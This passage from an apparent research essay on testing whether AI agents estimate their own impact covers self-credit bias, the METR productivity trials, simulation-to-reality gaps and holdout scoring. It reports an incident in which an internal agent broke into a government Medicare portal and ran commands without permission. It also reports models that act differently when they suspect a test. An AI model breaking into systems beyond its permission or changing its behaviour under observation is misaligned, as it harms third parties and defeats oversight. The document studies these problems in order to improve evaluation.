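*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agents take too much credit for shared results. Pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents played a game in which their result depended on the average of their two choices. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average share of credit agents took for successes was 0.031 higher than the share of blame they took for failures. The difference was 0.081 for people playing the same game. This shows a small self-serving tendency in one model, but nobody ran the game without one of the partners to measure how much each had contributed.

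*Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?* (McKenzie, 2016) compared survey participants' estimates of their counterfactual outcomes with the effects measured in an experiment built around a business-plan competition. Winners received about $50,000 each. When asked how they would have done without winning, they overestimated how much the prize had helped them stay in business and grow. Participants' answers also didn't show which groups gained most from winning.

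Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared what participants said about the effects of three US employment programmes with estimates from randomised experiments. Participants' answers had essentially no relationship to the estimated effects in two of the programmes and a modest one in the third. For one of those two programmes, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* found that the answers were instead related to how much help people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had changed since before the programme. An agent that credits itself with all nine new cancellations makes the same kind of before-and-after comparison.

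### Twenty per cent faster, or nineteen per cent slower

The clearest case is a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The experimenters then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

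| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured in the trial | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the believed and measured effects. Experts did no better. Economists forecast that tasks would take 39% less time with AI, and machine-learning researchers forecast 38% less.

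The developers had recorded the task times behind the measured result, so they knew roughly how long their work had taken. But they misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition. Suppose a typical task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who spent 119 minutes and believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, rather than 100.

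The developers could tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would make them faster or slower. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

### The follow-up and the survey

The 19% slowdown applies to experienced developers working on large, familiar projects with the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

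Both intervals are consistent with no effect, and the selection of developers and tasks makes the results harder to interpret. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the developers and tasks for which people expected AI to help most. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

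METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much. Because the true effect is so uncertain, the second trial can't show whether developers have become better at estimating it. A tester with a resettable shop can avoid this selection problem by running every chosen task both with and without the agent.

From February to April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group examined, possibly because they knew about the first trial. No experiment measured these workers' actual gains, so the answers are evidence of what they believe.

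The difference between speed and value comes partly from the choice of baseline. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week. The researcher might report saving almost a week, but without AI they might never have built the dashboard and might have spent the hour on something more useful.

### From developers to agents

METR's first trial shows that people can do a job many times, keep records of it and still be wrong about whether something helped. An agent that has only seen the shop while working there may not learn from experience alone what happens on nights when it is absent.

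But the developers were estimating how a tool affected their speed, while an agent in the shop estimates how its actions affect orders. The agent's task may be easier because it can look up the nightly job's schedule and rules, then work out which unpaid orders the job would have cancelled. The developers had no comparable record of how long a task would have taken under the other condition. However, the studies of completion claims show that agents often don't check their own records before reporting, so they may not look for the nightly job either.

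A tester can check whether an agent counts changes it didn't cause by varying how much happens without it. Suppose the tester prepares three copies of the shop in which the nightly job cancels no orders, seven orders and twenty orders, while the agent's own impact stays at two. An agent that understands its impact should report two each time. If it reports two, nine and twenty-two, it is counting the nightly job's cancellations as its own.

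## Whether accuracy in a test environment carries over

The fifth premise is that an agent that estimates its impact well in a copy of the shop also does so in the real shop. If the two arms show that an agent added two cancellations in the copy, that figure is correct for the copy, even if the copy has simulated customers and no payment company. But a correct measurement there doesn't make the agent's estimates reliable anywhere else.

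The real shop can differ from the copy in what an action causes, in what the agent can find out and in how the agent behaves. Different effects needn't make the agent less accurate. If cancelling order 17 leads to two more cancellations in the copy and three more in the real shop, an agent that checks each shop's rules can forecast both correctly. The studies below mostly compare simulated outcomes with real ones, and none scores an agent's impact estimates in both settings, so they show how much an agent would have to adjust its estimates but not whether it would make that adjustment.

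### Copies of outside services

A tester can't restore a payment company's records, so the test usually replaces such services with copies. Pysklo and colleagues built the replicas in Agent-Diff to an explicit standard. If f is the real service, f̂ the replica, r a request and S the state, then

f(r, S) = f̂(r, S) for every state S and every request r in R*,

where R* is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use. Both the reply and the new state have to match. Pysklo and colleagues checked this with automated tests against the live services and by probing unusual cases. But the tasks use only 108 kinds of request, and an agent that does damage by an unexpected route may well send one that nobody compared.

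*CompoWorld* (2026), which assembles synthetic environments for agents, similarly acknowledges that the tests it relies on "cannot cover the full complexity of real services". A language model makes up the responses for the 7.1% of its tools that its builders couldn't imitate in code.

A copied environment can also omit information that the real one would give the agent. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools with recorded responses from real ones. The experimenters first reconstructed the state before each real call, so that a simulator wouldn't fail just because a user's record was missing. A baseline simulator still returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. Simulating the tools in code roughly tripled the similarity to the real responses. If the real shop refuses a command with "order 17 is linked to another order" and the copy only returns "request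 failed", the agent will probably forecast worse in the test than in the shop.

Inaccurate details in a simulation may not matter for training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that a simulated weather service can return the wrong weather as long as the agent learns to choose the right tool, request the right city and read the reply. A test of impact needs a more accurate simulation, because the service's response is part of what the agent has to estimate.

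### Simulated customers

The most direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent and the benchmark's original grading. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and at a higher rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

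The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. They gave more details at the start, rarely showed frustration and seldom pushed back. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's.

In the no-action run nobody answers the customer, so the database ends up the same whether a person or a simulator plays the customer. The agent's average effect on completion would therefore be 14 percentage points smaller with people than with the simulator that gave the highest completion rate. An agent that had learned its success rate from that simulator would overstate its effect by the same amount, unless it allowed for the difference.

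An average can also hide larger errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) grouped τ-bench retail tasks by how many times GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks for each count from zero to five.

| Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |
| All six levels together | 45.2% |

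The simulated average across all six levels was 50% by design, so the overall gap is only about 5 points, but the average gap within a level was 15.1 points. Luck explains some of the first row, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will have no successes in five runs about one time in three, but it explains much less of the second row.

The gap also varied with the customers' dialect. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%) than with the first (50.6%). An agent's estimates could therefore carry over to some of a shop's customers but not others, and a tester who checks only the average would miss the difference.

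Simulated customers are an even weaker substitute when the outcome is the customer's opinion. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent higher than they did, by 18% of the scale for overall quality and 55% for resemblance to a person. An agent's forecast that "the customer will be happy to use this service again" could therefore match a simulated customer's opinion and still be wrong about a real customer.

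Better prompts may not fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave a simulator a description of how people had behaved. Some of its behaviour moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the gap in the agent's success rate widened. The problem also extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between the range of behaviour they produced and that of real users.

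### The Medicare portal

A sandbox contains only the people and systems that someone put there, and a run ends when the tester stops it. An incident in June 2026 shows how much these two limits can exclude. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small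 test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
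| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 10 November | The prime minister announces plans for an AI safety regulator |

If a tester had run the same task in a sandbox with a perfect copy of the portal and compared the two arms the next morning, the state difference would have included the test file, and a log would have shown what the agent read. The state difference would not have included the days staff spent investigating, the government inquiry, or the regulator, which came 144 days after the breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reports that the government accepted the inquiry's recommendation to consider changing the criminal law.

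Nobody can measure how much of this the agent caused, because the no-action arm would be Australia in 2026 without the breach, and no snapshot of that exists. The prime minister presented the regulator as a response to the breach, but Information Age describes the breach as giving the government "more fuel" for AI legislation, so some of this might have happened anyway.

The incident also shows that a test can affect systems outside the test environment. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places it in "internal training and evaluation". Restoring the company's sandbox would have reset the agent's files but left the test file on the portal. The file would then also have been present in any later no-action run, so subtracting that run's outcome would have left the file out of the agent's measured impact.

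An agent working on a research task could not have forecast a new regulator, but it could have stated beforehand that its next command would run on a government server without permission. An approver would have learned more from that statement than from an accurate count of changed files.

### When a language model plays the environment

Some systems can't be copied, so developers have a language model imitate them. The model reads the agent's command and predicts the real system's reply. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones. The paper gives several reasons for imitating an environment instead of running it, including irreversible operations and software that companies keep private.

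A simulated environment can let an agent succeed at something that is impossible in the real one. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) had agents complete tasks in two text games simulated by a language model, then replayed the same actions in the real games.

| Game and simulator | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 97% | 3% |
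| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld, prompted model | 92.5% | 45% |

Agents playing the real ALFWorld from the start completed 93% of the tasks, so the tasks weren't too hard. The prompted model would get one step wrong and then stay consistent with its mistake, so the agent reached its goal in a situation that could never have arisen in the real game. Trace2Env, the paper's own method, reconstructs the game's constraints and tracks their consequences from turn to turn. It rejected more actions, which lowered success in the simulator but made that success a better sign of success in the real game.

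Errors like these are especially dangerous when the agent makes the same mistake as the simulator. Suppose that cancelling order 17 in the real system also cancels the linked order, but the simulator omits this effect and the agent doesn't expect it. The agent forecasts one cancellation, the simulator produces one, and the tester marks the forecast as perfect. A better agent that forecasts two is marked wrong.

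Let τ be the real impact, τ + b the impact in the simulator, and τ + e the agent's estimate. The squared error that the tester records is

(e − b)² = e² + b² − 2eb.

If the agent's errors are unrelated to the simulator's, the last term averages to zero over many cases. The recorded error of every such agent then rises by the same amount, the average of b², so their ranking is still correct. If the errors tend to coincide, the last term lowers the recorded error, and an agent that makes exactly the simulator's mistakes gets a perfect score. Running the simulator more times won't reveal this.

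Using a different model as the simulator helps only if its mistakes differ from the agent's. Different models may well make mistakes on the same kinds of problems. Earlier research cited in *EnvSimBench* found that language models predict a program's results less accurately when more of its updates depend on one another. An agent and a simulator from different companies could therefore both overlook a linked order.

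Letting the simulator look things up removes some errors. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) considers company systems with millions of records, which can be impossible to copy because of privacy rules and cost. Its simulator makes as many read-only queries to the live system as it needs before predicting a reply. Li and colleagues used it to try out several possible runs and choose the best. With GPT-5.4 as the simulator and one run per task, success on τ-bench's shop tasks was 49%, compared with 5% for a simulator that predicted each reply in a single step.

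In the shop, such a simulator could read that order 17 is linked to another order. Unless it could also read the rule for cancelling linked orders, it would have to infer what the system does when one is cancelled. An agent with the same access would have to make the same inference, so a tester should compare a sample of the simulator's predictions with real executions before using it to score forecasts.

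### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that can tell a test from real use may act differently in each. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a Claude model's internal activity that showed signs the model recognised an evaluation in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

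*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because somebody is watching, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models in another.

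*SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots in simulation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed suspicion. An obvious hazard might both arouse suspicion and make a model more cautious, so the suspicion needn't have caused the caution. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, and then poured the liquid anyway. These figures compare episodes within a simulator, so they don't show how often a physical robot would act unsafely.

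Recognizing a test can change an agent's action, its impact estimate or both. Suppose an agent that suspects a test checks for links and separates the orders before cancelling order 17, so it causes one cancellation. In the real shop it skips those steps and causes two. If it forecasts one cancellation in both places, it scores perfectly in the test, but its forecast is too low in the real shop. The estimate can also get worse while the action stays the same, for example if the agent reads the whole log before reporting when it suspects a test but only skims it otherwise.

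An agent that recognises the test environment can also give a truthful answer that looks wrong. If it realises the shop is fake, for example, it might say that no real customer will lose an order. Evaluators should therefore state in the question that it concerns the records in the agent's current environment, whether or not anyone depends on them.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured in three ways how readily GPT-5.2 recognised an evaluation. In simulated deployments, all three measures were within 2.6 times their level in real use, whereas traditional evaluations gave much higher rates. A tester can also look for what reveals that a test is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute used real tasks from its staff's work with a coding agent, which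 lets it separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. The equivalent in the shop would be to put real customers' requests into the copy.

### Changing the shop, or restoring a real one

An easy way to look for problems is to vary the environment and check whether accuracy holds. The tester can change how orders are linked, when the nightly job runs, which software the shop uses and which model plays the customers. If an agent forecasts well only when the links are stored in their usual place, it has learned the layout of one shop. The tester should publish the accuracy for each variation, since an average could hide a large drop in one of them, and should withhold some variations from the agent's developers.

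Varying a test environment covers only the differences that somebody thought of. With GPT-4o as the agent, Seshadri and colleagues found success rates from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer. That range may not capture the full uncertainty, because results with people could fall outside it, as they did for most of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. The tester can then report whether the ranking of agents stays the same, as it may even if the size of every effect changes.

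Testing on real software that can be restored is better still. A shop can load last night's backup onto a spare server, with its actual rules, links and oddities that nobody would have thought to put in a synthetic copy. Gentzel and colleagues' finding that synthetic data can change which method looks best is a good reason to do this. But the backup includes only the shop's own systems. The tester must cut the connections to the payment company and to customers' inboxes, or the test will charge and email real people, and restoring the server won't undo either.

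### Asking where the estimate stops

The agent can also state which effects its estimate covers. For order 17 it might say, "I estimate two cancellations by eight o'clock. I can't tell what the payment company will do, or whether the customer will complain." This tells an approver what else to find out, and the tester can check some of it. The agent can give a probability that its estimate is off by more than one cancellation, and the tester can compute a Brier score for that probability over many copies of the shop.

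An agent could protect itself by calling everything uncertain, so the tester should also count how many effects it was willing to estimate. Mistakes that the agent is sure of are harder to catch, because an agent that has never heard of linked orders won't list them as a gap in its statement. If the warning concerns people outside the environment, the reruns can't show whether it was justified.

### Holding back some requests at random

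Evaluators can check estimates in the real shop without resetting anything. The agent makes a forecast for each request, and then a random draw determines whether it may act. The requests it may not act on are called a holdout. METR's first trial with developers used this design.

Each request reveals only one of the two outcomes, but the forecasts can still be scored. Suppose the agent acts on half the requests. Before the draw, the tester writes down a rough guess m of the outcome. If Y is what then happens, let

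Z = 2(Y − m) if the agent acts, and Z = −2(Y − m) if it is held back.

The average of Z over the draw is Y1 − Y0, whatever the guess. In the original shop example, Y is 9 if the agent acts and 7 if it doesn't. With a guess of 0, Z is either 18 or −14, which average to 2. With a guess of 8, Z is 2 either way. A good guess therefore removes much of the noise in Z.

The tester can score a forecast d by (Z − d)². The expected score is (Y1 − Y0 − d)² plus the variance of Z. That variance is the same for every forecast, so the rule is proper and the tester can fairly compare two agents' forecasts for the same requests. The tester must fix the forecasts and the guess before the draw, and the forecast must not influence the draw. If the agent acts on a share q of requests instead of half, the factor of 2 becomes 1/q when it acts and 1/(1 − q) when it doesn't.

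A shop that relies on its agent won't want to withhold it from half the requests. A 5% holdout of 4,000 requests leaves 200 without the agent. If customers order 60% of the time with the agent and 50% without it, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect an agent whose forecasts are 10 points too high on average, but not one whose forecasts are 3 points too high.

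Holdouts have other limits too:

- They test forecasts against averages over many requests, and can't settle what the agent did to one customer.
- The requests can affect one another. If the agent sells the last lamp, a customer in the holdout can't buy it, so the holdout doesn't show a shop without the agent.
- Staff may keep important requests out of the draw, much as developers in METR's second trial held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.
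- Late effects take as long to appear as they do in ordinary life, and somebody has to keep looking for them.

Whether accuracy carries over is hardest to check when harm is rare and irreversible. If an agent permanently loses a customer's records once in 10,000 requests, a live test of 4,000 requests will probably include no such loss, and if it does include one, a real customer has lost their records. A tester can rerun the action only in a copy of the system, where the records can be restored and the customer is usually simulated.
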